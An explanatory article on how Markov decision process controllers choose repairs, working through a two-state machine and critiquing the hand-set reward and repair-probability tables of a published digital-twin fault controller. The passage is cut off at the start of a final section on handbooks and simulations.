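# Hand-set rewards and repair probabilities in Markov decision process controllers, and what happens when they do not match the real faults

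## How a Markov decision process chooses repairs

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step, a decision-maker sees what state a system is in and picks an action. The system then moves to a new state, which depends partly on the action and partly on chance. Deciding when to replace an ageing machine is a classic example. Engineers have also used MDPs in automatic controllers that watch a system for faults and decide which repair to try, if any.

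The controller's behavior depends mostly on two tables of numbers. The reward table scores each action in each state, and the repair table gives the probability that a given repair clears a given fault. A designer with years of repair records could estimate those probabilities by counting. Often there are no records, so the designer fills in both tables from engineering judgement, as Najafi and Mirzaei (2026), in *Optimal Sequential Decision-Making for Error Propagation Mitigation in Digital Twins*, did for a digital twin (a virtual model of a physical system that takes in data from the real one). How much a bad guess matters depends on how the controller uses the tables to choose an action. A machine with two states is enough to show this.

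### A machine with two states

Suppose a machine has two **states**, healthy (which engineers often call nominal) and faulty. At each step the operator chooses one of three **actions**: wait, reset the machine, or replace the failed part.

The **transition probabilities** describe how the state changes at each step. If nobody attempts a repair, a healthy machine breaks down with probability 0.1 and a faulty one stays faulty. These probabilities form the baseline transition matrix. The repair probabilities, written ρ, are the probabilities that a repair action fixes a faulty machine, which are 0.3 for a reset and 0.9 for a replacement.

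The **reward** is the score for taking an action in a state. Suppose each step scores 1 if the machine is healthy and 0 if it is faulty. A reset subtracts 0.5 from the score, and a replacement subtracts 2.

| Action | Reward when healthy | Reward when faulty | ρ when faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reset | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Replace | −1 | −2 | 0.9 |

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) points out that multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, does not change the best choices. Only the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards matter.

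The **discount factor** γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ to the power t, so with γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value. A common rule of thumb puts the planning horizon at 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is ten in this example.

A **policy** is a rule for choosing actions, and the **value** of a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards from there on. Grand-Clément proves that with finitely many states and actions, there is always a policy that assigns one fixed action to each state and is best from every starting state. More elaborate policies, such as "reset twice, then replace" or "toss a coin", therefore do no better in this model. A repair policy can be written as a short list of one action per state, and this machine has only nine possible lists.

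The equation that picks out the best one is the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of { R(a, s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }

Here R(a, s) is the reward for action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The value of a state is the reward the best action earns now plus the discounted average value of the next state. Although V appears on both sides, the equation has exactly one solution. Applying the right-hand side to any two guesses for V shrinks the gap between them by at least the discount factor γ, so repeated passes bring all guesses towards the same answer.

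### Solving it by hand

Waiting is clearly right when the machine is healthy, since a repair would cost something and change nothing. Suppose the operator replaces the part whenever the machine is faulty. The two values must then satisfy:

V(healthy) = 1 + 0.9 × (0.9 V(healthy) + 0.1 V(faulty))

V(faulty) = −2 + 0.9 × (0.9 V(healthy) + 0.1 V(faulty))

The brackets are identical, so the values differ by exactly 3, and a line of algebra gives V(healthy) = 7.3 and V(faulty) = 4.3. Is replacing really the best response to a fault? Put those values into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for each action in the faulty state:

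- Wait: 0 + 0.9 × 4.3 = 3.87
- Reset: −0.5 + 0.9 × (0.3 × 7.3 + 0.7 × 4.3) = 4.18
- Replace: −2 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 7.3 + 0.1 × 4.3) = 4.30

Replacing wins, so the policy satisfies the Bellman equation and is optimal. It wins by 0.12, which isn't much.

There is a more revealing way to write the same comparison. Every option includes the 3.87 that comes from leaving the fault alone. On top of that, a repair adds its own reward plus γ × ρ × G, where G is the gain from repair: the value of being nominal next step minus the expected value of the next state if nobody repairs anything. Here G is 7.3 − 4.3 = 3. The reset adds −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 3 = 0.31, and the replacement adds −2 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 0.43. So the reward table enters the comparison by simple addition, while each repair probability enters multiplied by the gain. (The gain itself comes out of both tables, which is why changing one entry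 can shift the scores of actions it doesn't belong to.)

If a reset works 40% of the time instead of 30%, the values become 7.55 and 4.82, replacing a part in the faulty state scores only 4.55, and the best policy is to reset. The switch happens at a reset probability of about 0.344. If the reset probability stays at 0.3, resetting also becomes the best policy once a replacement costs more than about 2.26 instead of 2. Choosing the right repair therefore requires both the reward table and the probability table.

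### How many attempts a repair takes

A repair with success probability ρ takes 1/ρ attempts on average. Let N be that average. The first attempt always happens, and with probability 1 − ρ it fails, leaving the operator with another N attempts on average. So N = 1 + (1 − ρ)N, which gives N = 1/ρ. On average, the reset needs 3.3 attempts and the replacement 1.1. This assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. If a reset failed because a circuit board has cracked, the next reset will fail too.

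The replacement loses less reward per cured fault than the reset. Each attempt incurs a repair penalty, 0.5 for the reset and 2 for the replacement, and uses up a step in which a healthy machine would have earned 1. The reset takes 3.33 attempts on average, so it loses 1.5 × 3.33 = 5, while the replacement takes 1.11 and loses 3 × 1.11 = 3.33. If only the repair penalties counted, the reset would lose less, at 0.5 × 3.33 = 1.67 against 2 × 1.11 = 2.22.

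That makes replacement look like a runaway winner, and the Bellman equation had it ahead by a whisker. The difference comes from two things the simple sum leaves out: discounting, and the fact that a repaired machine can break again. If an operator always uses the same repair, with reward r in the faulty state, and f is the chance of a breakdown per step, the gap between the healthy value and the faulty value works out as:

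V(healthy) − V(faulty) = (1 − r) / (1 − γ(1 − f) + γρ)

The better repair is the one with the smaller gap, because a healthy machine loses value only through breakdowns, and a smaller gap means each breakdown loses less. When breakdowns are very rare and γ is close to 1, the formula approaches the simple sum, (1 − r)/ρ, which is the shortfall per attempt times the number of attempts. With f = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the gaps are 3.26 for the reset and 3.00 for the replacement. A fast repair is worth less when the horizon is short or the machine soon breaks again.

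### Value iteration

Guessing and checking a policy works for two states. For more states, a standard method is value iteration, which starts with every value at zero, computes new values from the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and repeats until the values stop changing. The first pass gives the best achievable score with one step left, the second with two steps left, and so on.

On the two-state machine, the best action in the faulty state changes between passes, which the final answer doesn't show. In the first three passes the best action is to wait, in the fourth it is to reset, and from the fifth onwards it is to replace the part. The probabilities and rewards stay the same, but each pass adds one step to the time left before the machine is scrapped, and with three steps or fewer left, a repair isn't worthwhile.

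The policy also settles long before the values do. The choice of repair does not change after the fifth pass, when the values are only 3.44 and 0.44. Each further pass closes a tenth of the remaining distance to their limits of 7.3 and 4.3. The values converge more slowly when γ is closer to 1. According to Grand-Clément, the work that most solution methods need grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ).

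### When nobody can see the fault

So far the operator has known whether the machine was faulty. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) has the same states, actions and rewards, but the controller receives only an observation, such as an alarm, whose probability depends on the hidden state. It keeps a belief b, a probability for each state, and updates it by Bayes' rule after taking action a and observing z. The new belief in state s′ is proportional to O(s′, z) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s), where O(s′, z) is the chance of observing z in state s′ and the sum runs over the states s the system might have been in. Suppose an alarm sounds in 80% of the steps when the machine is faulty and in 10% of the steps when it is healthy. If the machine is known to be healthy at the start, one step of waiting followed by an alarm puts the chance of a fault at only 47%, and a second alarm one step later raises it to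 90%. The policy now assigns actions to beliefs instead of states, so the best choice may be to wait for the second alarm. Such a policy is harder to compute because there are infinitely many possible beliefs. *Recovery Control in Replicated Systems through Autonomous Multiagent Rollout* (Hammar and Li, 2026) studies a service that runs as N interchangeable copies, any of which may have failed unseen. The belief has 2 to the power N entries and no efficient algorithm finds the exact optimum, so the paper uses an approximation.

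A hidden Markov model (HMM) also has hidden states and observations, but no actions or rewards. Given a long record of sensor readings, a fitting algorithm estimates how likely each hidden state is to follow another and which readings each state tends to produce. A second calculation then labels each moment with its most likely state. This can supply the fault states and baseline transition matrix for a repair controller, and Najafi and Mirzaei take both from an HMM. They get the observation probabilities for their POMDP by comparing the HMM's labels with the true states, which they know because they simulated the data. If the record contains no repairs, an HMM can't be used to tell whether a repair works. Shani and Meek avoided that problem in *Improving Existing Fault Recovery Policies* (2009) by adapting the Baum–Welch algorithm, a method for fitting HMMs, to logs that contained repair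 actions.

### Where the numbers come from

Shani and Meek had data centres in mind, where software already handles many repairs. *Making life better one large system at a time* (Goldszmidt, 2012) describes Microsoft's Autopilot system, which picks one of four responses to a failed computer: do nothing, reboot it, reinstall its software image, or replace it. Computer networks are another common setting. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (2024) treats the recovery of a hacked network node as a machine replacement problem, and *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) uses three states and three actions, barely more than the machine above.

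*A Mission Based Fault Reconfiguration Framework for Spacecraft Applications* (Nasir, Atkins and Kolmanovsky, 2012) uses an MDP to decide how a satellite should carry on after losing a gyroscope or a reaction wheel (a spinning wheel that turns the craft). The planner in *Online tree-based planning for active spacecraft fault estimation and collision avoidance* chooses manoeuvres partly to find out what has broken. *Decision-making based on Markov decision process in integrated artificial reasoning framework* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies an MDP to a nuclear plant, choosing how hard to run it while a pump motor wears out.

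A designer can measure some of the inputs, most easily the repair times. Shani and Meek put a service restart at 5 seconds, a reboot at about 10 minutes and a reinstallation at about 2 hours, and these times can serve as the costs if only downtime matters. Designers can measure observation probabilities wherever someone can create faults on purpose and count the alarms, as Hammar and Li did on a testbed. They can estimate baseline transitions from a long enough record of the system running without intervention, though these are sometimes set by hand instead. Hammar and Li, for example, let the user choose how likely their replicas are to fail.

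Rewards are harder to set when they cover more than time. Kim and colleagues assign a reward of 1 to a step at full power and −100 to a failed motor, because they consider a shutdown very costly. That is reasonable, but the value −100 can't be measured directly.

In principle, repair probabilities can be measured by trying each repair on each fault many times and recording the results. Google has something close to such a record, and *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on the company's past repairs to predict whether a machine will pass its next test after a given action. A new system has no such history, and its owner will rarely agree to build one by trying every repair on every fault, including the useless and expensive combinations, so the designer sets the probabilities by hand.

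## A worked case: four error states, six repairs and two hand-set tables

The controller Najafi and Mirzaei published in April 2026 has four states and six actions, so it is small enough to solve with a calculator. They printed both of the tables they set by hand.

The controller maintains the digital twin of a simple machine. The machine has six modules: an actuator, a weight on a damped spring that the actuator pushes, two sensors that measure the weight's position, a fusion step that blends their readings (60% sensor A, 40% sensor B), and a final step that turns the motion into a performance score. The twin has a surrogate for each module, a short formula that predicts the module's next output from its recent inputs and outputs. The difference between the surrogate's output and the machine's is called the residual, and different faults leave different patterns in it.

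The machine and the method for detecting its faults come from a companion study, *Hidden Markov Inference Framework for Error Propagation Mitigation in Modular Digital Twins*, which Najafi and Mirzaei posted in February 2026. Both papers use a more detailed physics simulation in place of a physical machine.

### The four states

- **Nominal:** the system is healthy and needs no repair.
- **Noisy sensor:** the readings from one or both sensors have become more erratic.
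- **Changed dynamics:** the machine no longer responds as its surrogate expects, for example because the spring has lost stiffness.
- **Drift:** a slowly growing offset has crept into the readings.

To test their fault detection, Najafi and Mirzaei created the three faults by adding random noise to the sensor channels, shrinking the position response, and adding a steadily growing offset to sensor A. An HMM then sorted the residuals into four groups, and a matching algorithm paired each group with the state it overlapped most.

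They chose to use four error states. When they fitted HMMs with two to nine states to residuals from the same machine, eight states scored best on a standard measure that trades fit against complexity.

### The repair table

Five of the six actions are repairs, and the sixth is to do nothing. Each repair has a nonzero success probability in exactly one fault state:

| Repair | What it does | Fault it targets | ρ |
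|---|---|---|---|
| Down-weight sensor A | Gives sensor A less say in the blended reading | Noisy sensor | 0.60 |
| Down-weight sensor B | Gives sensor B less say in the blended reading | Noisy sensor | 0.60 |
| Increase filtering | Smooths the sensor signals more heavily | Noisy sensor | 0.40 |
| Re-identify the plant | Refits the surrogate of the spring and weight to recent data | Changed dynamics | 0.70 |
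| Correct the bias | Subtracts the estimated offset from the readings | Drift | 0.80 |

Najafi and Mirzaei justify these numbers by how each repair works. Down-weighting a sensor gets 0.60 because it reduces the noise without removing it. Filtering has an even milder effect, so it gets 0.40. Re-identification gets 0.70 because it re-estimates the parameters that have changed. Bias correction gets the highest, 0.80, because the HMM supplies a precise estimate of the offset to subtract.

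These are sensible reasons for the order of the numbers, but they don't explain why down-weighting should work 60% of the time rather than 45% or 75%.

Most entries in the repair-probability table are zero. Changed dynamics and drift each have only one repair with any chance of working. A noisy sensor is the only fault that more than one repair can fix. The two down-weighting actions have the same probability of fixing it, although the state doesn't record which sensor is noisy.

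### The reward table

| Action | Nominal | Noisy sensor | Changed dynamics | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | +1.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Down-weight sensor A | −0.1 | +0.7 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Down-weight sensor B | −0.1 | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Increase filtering | −0.1 | +0.4 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Re-identify the plant | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.9 | −0.2 |
| Correct the bias | −0.2 | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.8 |

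Najafi and Mirzaei designed the table around three principles:

1. In the nominal state, doing nothing earns the most, which discourages needless repairs.
2. In each fault state, the repair aimed at that fault earns the most.
3. An unrelated or costly action in a fault state earns a small penalty, for wasted computing or for disturbing the model without reason.

The numbers follow the first two principles exactly and the third loosely. Of the ten ways to apply an unrelated repair to a fault, six carry a penalty, two score zero, and two earn a small positive reward (filtering during drift, and bias correction when the dynamics have changed).

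The second principle matters most here. A designer who gives the largest reward in each fault state to the repair they believe is right has already written down a policy. Value iteration could still produce a different policy if another repair had a much better chance of working, so it's worth checking whether that happens in this case.

### From repair probabilities to transitions

The planner needs a full set of transition probabilities for every action, and Najafi and Mirzaei build them all from one baseline matrix, in which each step lasts 0.02 seconds:

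| From | To nominal | To noisy sensor | To changed dynamics | To drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.9970 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| Noisy sensor | 0.0030 | 0.9846 | 0.0010 | 0.0114 |
| Changed dynamics | 0.0010 | 0.0021 | 0.9071 | 0.0898 |
| Drift | 0.0070 | 0.0161 | 0.1207 | 0.8562 |

A repair then mixes this baseline with a certain return to nominal:

A(a) = (1 − ρ) × A(baseline) + ρ × (move to nominal)

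The mixing happens row by row, because ρ depends on the state as well as the action. The repair works with probability ρ, in which case the next state is nominal. Otherwise the system behaves as it would have without the repair.

When the error state is a noisy sensor and the repair is to down-weight sensor A, ρ = 0.6. The new row is 0.4 times the baseline row, with 0.6 added to the nominal entry, which gives 0.6012, 0.3938, 0.0004 and 0.0046. The chance of being nominal at the next step is slightly above 0.6 because a noisy sensor sometimes clears up without help.

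When ρ is zero, the row stays at the baseline. A useless repair, including any repair on a healthy system, therefore reduces the reward and has no other effect.

### Solving it

The discount factor is 0.99, so the planning horizon is about 100 steps, or 2 seconds. We can solve this case the same way as the two-state machine, by guessing a policy and then checking it.

The obvious guess is to do nothing when the system is nominal, down-weight sensor A when a sensor is noisy, re-identify the plant when the dynamics have changed, and correct the bias during drift. Write N, S, C and D for the values of the four states in that order. They must satisfy:

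N = 1.0 + 0.99 × (0.9970 N + 0.0010 S + 0.0010 C + 0.0010 D)

S = 0.7 + 0.99 × (0.6012 N + 0.3938 S + 0.0004 C + 0.0046 D)

C = 0.9 + 0.99 × (0.7003 N + 0.0006 S + 0.2721 C + 0.0269 D)

D = 0.8 + 0.99 × (0.8014 N + 0.0032 S + 0.0241 C + 0.1712 D)

The solution is N = 99.91, S = 99.42, C = 99.77 and D = 99.67. A system that earned 1 at every step forever would have a value of 100, so faults barely reduce this controller's value. Starting from the nominal state, the expected number of faults within the discounted horizon is about 0.3, and each fault lowers the value by 0.29 on average, which accounts for the 0.09 gap between N and 100.

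The values are close together because repairs work quickly and because attempting the right repair earns nearly as much as being healthy. Najafi and Mirzaei also remark on how close the values are, but attribute it only to the high repair probabilities. A noisy sensor lasts about 1.65 steps under this policy, and each of those steps earns 0.7 instead of 1, so the fault lowers the value by about 0.3 × 1.65 = 0.49. If down-weighting earned −0.5 instead of +0.7, with the same repair probability, the drop would be about 2.5.

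### Comparing two repairs

It remains to check that no other action does better. The construction of the transition matrix makes this easy. Let B be the expected value of the next state if nobody repairs anything. An action with repair probability ρ leads to an expected next value of

(1 − ρ) × B + ρ × N = B + ρ × (N − B)

The bracket N − B is the gain from repair, G. So the full score of action a in state s is R(a, s) + γB + γρG. The term γB is the same for every action in that state, and it cancels when two actions are compared:

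score(a) − score(b) = [R(a, s) − R(b, s)] + γ × (ρ of a − ρ of b) × G

The difference in value between two actions in the same state is the difference in their rewards, plus γ times the difference in their repair probabilities times G, the gain from repair. The rest of the model, including the baseline matrix, affects the comparison only through G.

The gains follow from the values above. They are 0.488 for a noisy sensor, 0.155 for changed dynamics and 0.236 for drift. In the two-state machine the gain was 3. Leaving out the shared γB, the actions score as follows in each fault state:

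| Action | Noisy sensor | Changed dynamics | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −0.50 | −1.00 | −0.80 |
| Down-weight sensor A | **0.99** | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Down-weight sensor B | 0.89 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Increase filtering | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Re-identify the plant | −0.30 | **1.01** | −0.20 |
| Correct the bias | 0.00 | 0.10 | **0.99** |

The guess was right. In the nominal state, no repair changes what happens next, so the best action depends only on the rewards, and doing nothing has a reward at least 1.1 higher than any repair.

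For changed dynamics and drift, the best repair scores about 0.9 higher than the second best, and most of that gap comes from the reward table. The reward for re-identifying the plant is 0.8 higher than for bias correction, while its 70% chance of working adds only 0.99 × 0.7 × 0.155 = 0.11.

The choice of repair is closer for the noisy sensor. Down-weighting sensor A beats filtering by 0.3 in reward, plus 0.99 × 0.2 × 0.488 = 0.10 because it is more likely to work. It beats down-weighting sensor B by 0.1, all from the reward table, since the two have the same repair probability. If Najafi and Mirzaei had swapped the rewards of 0.7 and 0.6, the controller would down-weight sensor B instead.

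So value iteration never overrules the designer here. In every state the best action is simply the one with the largest number in its column of the reward table, and no other action has a better repair probability. Najafi and Mirzaei report that value iteration took about 2,300 passes to settle the values to ten decimal places. The policy was already correct after the first pass, when the solver had looked only at immediate rewards. (The two-state machine needed five passes, because its best repair was the one with the worst immediate reward.)

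### Simulation results

Najafi and Mirzaei tested the policy in simulation against six others:

- **The POMDP policy** sees only the HMM's labels. They are right 99.5% of the time for nominal, 80% for changed dynamics and 99.6% for drift, but only 21% for a noisy sensor. The HMM labels a noisy sensor as nominal the other 79% of the time, because extra noise widens the spread of the residuals without shifting their average much.
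- **Q-learning and REINFORCE** are two methods that learn a policy by trial and error. They practised on 5,000 and 10,000 simulated runs without using the tables directly in their updates.
- **The two-in-a-row rule** applies the standard repair once the same fault label has appeared twice running.
- **Multi-criteria scoring** comes from the companion study. It ranks the five repairs on five weighted criteria, such as cost and stability, and picks the top one without planning ahead.
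- **No intervention** always does nothing.

Each policy had 1,000 simulated runs of 20 seconds. The return is the discounted total reward. The mismatch rate is the share of time that a policy's action differs from the action the MDP policy would take in the true state.

| Policy | Mean return | Share of time nominal | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP (sees the true state) | 99.4 | 99.5% | 0% |
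| POMDP | 93.9 | 94.0% | 8.7% |
| Q-learning | 90.5 | 92.1% | 12.3% |
| REINFORCE | 89.7 | 91.6% | 13.1% |
| Two-in-a-row rule | 81.6 | 87.2% | 21.4% |
| Multi-criteria scoring | 72.9 | 81.2% | 63.7% |
| No intervention | 66.6 | 52.5% | 100% |

The MDP return is lower than the 99.91 calculated above because the simulator runs in continuous time, where the highest possible return is about 99.5 instead of 100.

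The simulator uses the same baseline matrix, repair probabilities and reward table as the planner. Down-weighting a noisy sensor works 60% of the time in simulation because Najafi and Mirzaei programmed it to. The simulated average matched the theoretical value to within 0.02%, which, as they point out, confirms that the code is consistent with itself. The results show how the policies compare if the tables are right, but not whether down-weighting would work that often on a real sensor.

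Within that limit, the comparison shows that the POMDP policy loses 5.5 points of return because it cannot see the true state. Noisy sensors cause nearly all the trouble. The policy takes 0.34 seconds on average to respond to a noisy sensor, compared with 0.05 seconds for changed dynamics and 0.03 seconds for drift.

Multi-criteria scoring does 21 points worse than the POMDP policy. Najafi and Mirzaei conclude that planning ahead is worth about four times as much as perfect fault detection would be. I would put less weight on that ratio, because the scoring method is a weak opponent. It

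 holds each choice for at least half a second, so one wrong label can lock in 25 steps of the wrong repair. The two-in-a-row rule involves no planning either, and it recovers 8.7 of the 21 points.

The scoring method's low return also depends heavily on the reward table. The method keeps the system nominal 81% of the time, against 52.5% with no intervention, but its return is only 6.3 points higher because it keeps repairing a healthy system. In this model a needless repair does no harm, but it scores between −0.1 and −0.5, whereas doing nothing scores +1. With milder penalties for needless repairs, the same behavior would earn a much higher return.

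Najafi and Mirzaei attribute the POMDP policy's low mismatch rate to caution: when it can't tell a noisy sensor from a healthy system, it does nothing. Part of their explanation doesn't fit their tables. If the controller thinks the two states are equally likely, doing nothing earns 0.25 on average and down-weighting sensor A earns 0.30. They argue that future rewards outweigh this difference, but future rewards also favor down-weighting, because it probably fixes a noisy sensor and, if the system is healthy, leads to the same next state as doing nothing. The caution more likely arises because the controller starts out almost certain that the system is healthy and, with 79% of the noisy-sensor labels reading "nominal", takes a while to reach even odds.

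Some of the published figures also disagree with each other:

- **The mismatch rate for no intervention should be about 47.5%, not 100%.** Doing nothing is the correct action whenever the system is nominal, which is 52.5% of the time.
- **The shares of time nominal vary between experiments.** In a separate test of different discount factors, the shares were about 62% for no intervention, 93–94% for multi-criteria scoring and 96–97% for the POMDP policy. Working from the baseline matrix, a system that starts nominal and runs for 20 seconds without repairs should be nominal about 60% of the time. The 52.5% is close to the long-run share, 52.6%.
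- **The spread of the returns looks too small.** Najafi and Mirzaei give a standard deviation of 5.2 for no intervention. Under their own tables, the timing of the first fault alone would produce a standard deviation of about 39, since some runs have no fault within the horizon and others have one almost immediately.

None of this changes the order of the policies, which also mostly held when the tables were varied, but the exact sizes of the gaps between policies are less reliable. Solving the model for the policy of no intervention gives a mean return of 67.9, close to the simulated 66.6, so that figure holds up too.

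### How much of the model came from data

Najafi and Mirzaei describe the baseline matrix and the observation probabilities as data-driven, and say that only the repair probabilities and the rewards rest on engineering judgement. That description is fair for the observation probabilities, because the simulation supplies the true states, but it is more doubtful for the baseline matrix.

An HMM can learn how often faults occur only from a record in which they occur at a realistic rate. In the companion study, Najafi and Mirzaei injected the faults on a fixed schedule. The system was nominal for the first 5 seconds, then had noisy sensors until 10 seconds, changed dynamics until 14.5 seconds, and drift until the run ended at 20 seconds. It never returned to the nominal state. Even a perfect HMM could not learn from this record how often a real machine breaks down, or how often a fault clears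 up without help.

The later paper uses the same digital twin. It describes calibration using ten simulated runs with different random noise but gives no fault schedule. If it reused the earlier paper's schedule, all ten runs contain the same sequence of faults.

The nominal row of the matrix suggests where its numbers came from. After averaging the fitted matrices, Najafi and Mirzaei smoothed the result with a constant of 0.001, so that no state could trap the system forever. This kind of smoothing adds 0.001 to each of the four entries in a row and divides by the new total, 1.004. Start with a row that never leaves nominal, (1, 0, 0, 0), and the result is:

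- staying nominal: 1.001 / 1.004 = 0.9970
- moving to each fault: 0.001 / 1.004 = 0.0010

Those match the published numbers to all four decimal places. Even the schedule's single departure from nominal doesn't show up. One departure in 250 steps is a rate of 0.004, which smoothing would raise to about 0.005. So the three faults appear equally likely, at one in a thousand per step, because of the smoothing constant, not anything the HMM found in the data.

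The other rows don't resemble the companion study's schedule either. In the matrix, changed dynamics lasts 11 steps on average, or about 0.2 seconds, and drift lasts 7 steps. In the schedule they last 4.5 and 5.5 seconds. In the matrix, drift also has a 12% chance of turning into changed dynamics at each step, which never happens in the schedule. The later paper may have used a different schedule, or some of the fitted HMMs may have switched rapidly between the two labels, but the published description doesn't include enough detail to tell.

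The smoothing constant has a large effect on how useful the controller appears. A constant of 0.0001 would have prevented traps just as well. If only the nominal row is changed to match that value, faults become ten times rarer. The return from never repairing anything then rises from 67.9 to 96.2, while the best policy's return rises from 99.9 to almost 100, so the benefit of having a controller shrinks from 32 points to about 4. The best repair for each fault stays the same because the reward table already ranked it first.

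## Setting repair probabilities without repair records

Najafi and Mirzaei chose their repair probabilities by reasoning about how each repair works. Other designers have converted risk ratings, questioned experts, looked up values in handbooks or run simulations, and some have assumed that the right repair always works. The planner uses all these probabilities in the same way, although some are based on more observation than others.

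### What the number stands for

Describing a repair by a single probability is an old idea. In *Imperfect Repair* (1983), the statisticians Mark Brown and Frank Proschan modelled a machine that wears out with age. Each time it fails, a repair makes it as good as new with probability p. Otherwise the machine runs again, but it is as worn as it was just before it failed.

If the failure rate at age t is r(t), full restorations happen at rate p × r(t), because each one needs a failure followed by a fully successful repair. Suppose the failure rate rises in proportion to age and p is 0.25. The machine then fails four times per full restoration on average, but the average time between restorations is only twice a new machine's average time to failure, so the machine fails twice as often as it would with perfect repairs. If the failure rate doesn't depend on age, p has no effect on how often the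 machine fails.

The repair probability ρ in an MDP controller is similar, except that a failed repair leaves the fault in place. Both models treat repair as all or nothing and give every attempt the same chance of success.

Designers of fault-tolerant computers use a broader number called fault coverage, which is the chance that the system detects a fault and recovers from it. Small changes in coverage can greatly affect predicted reliability. Suppose a system has two computers, either of which can do the job alone, and each has a 1% chance of failing during a mission. Both fail with probability 0.0001, and exactly one fails with probability 0.0198. When one fails, the mission continues only if the system detects the failure and switches to the other computer, which happens with probability c. The chance of losing the mission is therefore 0.0001 + 0.0198 × (1 − c).

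| Coverage c | Chance of losing the mission | Compared with perfect coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.010% | 1 |
| 99% | 0.030% | 3 times |
| 95% | 0.109% | 11 times |
| 90% | 0.208% | 21 times |
| 50% | 1.000% | 100 times |

Lowering coverage from 100% to 99% triples the predicted losses. At 50%, two computers lose the mission 1% of the time, the same as one computer alone. With 99% coverage, adding a third computer slightly raises the predicted losses, from 0.0298% to 0.0301% of missions, because the extra machine is one more thing that can fail unnoticed.

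Coverage and ρ are easy to confuse. In the digital twin, the HMM recognises a noisy sensor 21% of the time and down-weighting works 60% of the time, which is ρ. A controller that acted only on the latest label would therefore clear about 13% of noisy sensors per step, which is the coverage. A designer who entered coverage as ρ in a POMDP would count the missed detections twice.

Designers can also misjudge repair probabilities when a system tries mild repairs before drastic ones. *Domain-Specific Reliability Modeling* (2001) represents this kind of escalating recovery as a Markov chain. Suppose a restart clears 90 faults out of 100, and a reboot would clear 92 of the same 100. If the two were independent, trying both would leave 0.8 faults on average. But a reboot mostly clears the same faults as a restart. If it clears only 2 of the 10 that survive a restart, 8 faults remain. For the reboot,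 the designer needs the success rate on faults that a restart has failed to fix, which is 20% in this example, rather than the overall rate of 92%.

### Reasoning from the mechanism

A designer who knows how a repair works can usually tell how large its effect will be, but turning that into a probability takes another step. Suppose a controller blends two sensors and one becomes noisy. Cutting the noisy sensor's weight from 60% to 20% removes two-thirds of the noise it adds to the blend. Whether the system then counts as healthy depends on how noisy the sensor was.

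Suppose the added noise is spread evenly between 1 and 4 times the healthy limit, and the repair brings it back to normal only if it starts below 3 times the limit. The repair then works in two-thirds of cases. If the noise is spread evenly between 1 and 6 times the limit, the same repair works in 40% of cases. The repair probability therefore depends on the mix of faults as well as on the repair, and nobody knows the mix without records.

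Designers can also calculate how fast parts wear out from physics, though small errors in the inputs can greatly change the result. Kim and colleagues suggest using the Larson–Miller relation for a heat exchanger whose hot metal slowly deforms under load. The time to failure in hours is 10 to the power (LMP/T − 20), where T is the temperature in kelvin and LMP is a number that depends on the material and the stress. With an LMP of 20,000 and a temperature of 800 kelvin, the predicted life is 100,000 hours. If the temperature is actually 820 kelvin, a difference of 2.5%, the predicted life is about 24,600 hours, roughly a quarter as long.

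The worked example, the nuclear plant's pump motor, doesn't use the relation. The report on the framework, which Idaho National Laboratory posted in August 2025, contains two sets of transition tables, one for a motor that degrades slowly and one for a motor that degrades fast. At full power, a healthy motor has a 1% chance per step of becoming endangered in the slow tables and a 40% chance in the fast ones. The best plan is to run at full power throughout with the slow tables, but it includes running at 80% with the fast ones.

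The paper doesn't give a source for either set of probabilities. One of its reviewers, Elvan Sahin of Virginia Tech, asked whether they came from data, experts or simulations. One row of the slow tables adds up to 0.96 instead of 1. The example is only an illustration, and a failed motor in it stays failed, so every repair probability is zero.

### Converting risk ratings

Many companies already have a list of what can go wrong with their products. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through a system part by part and gives each possible failure three ratings from 1 to 10, for how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. Luttermann, Baake and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Computation of Therapies Using Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, turn such a list into an MDP that chooses medical treatments. Their formula for the chance that an action succeeds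 is:

p = (10 − rating) / 9

The formula converts a rating of 1 to a probability of 1, and a rating of 10 to a probability of 0. For a test, it uses the detectability rating. For a treatment, it uses the failure's occurrence rating after the treatment is in place. That rating defaults to 1, so treatments always work unless the designer enters a higher rating. A treatment with a rating of 4 works 67% of the time.

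Luttermann and colleagues mention that the formula could also divide by 10 instead of 9. The same rating of 4 would then give 60%, and no treatment could do better than 90%. The ratings can't be used to decide which formula is right, because they only rank the failures. A team that rates one failure 2 and another 4 has agreed that the second is worse, but not by how much. Dividing by 9 makes every step on the scale worth the same amount, about 11 percentage points.

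In their example, a patient may have fluid in the lungs, and this failure has a detectability rating of 9, so the test for it succeeds one time in nine and takes nine attempts on average. The ratings are made up, but the result shows a problem with the conversion. In an ordinary FMEA, a 9 means that existing checks will probably miss the failure, not that repeating the same check nine times can be expected to find it.

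Luttermann and colleagues considered using a POMDP, which would allow for tests that give wrong results. They point out that the observation probabilities it needs are very hard to obtain in medicine. In their MDP, a test can fail to give a result, but any result it gives is correct.

This method fills the whole table without any new work from the experts. However, the same ratings also determine the rewards, so a mistaken rating can distort both tables.

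### Handbooks, simulations and deliberate faults

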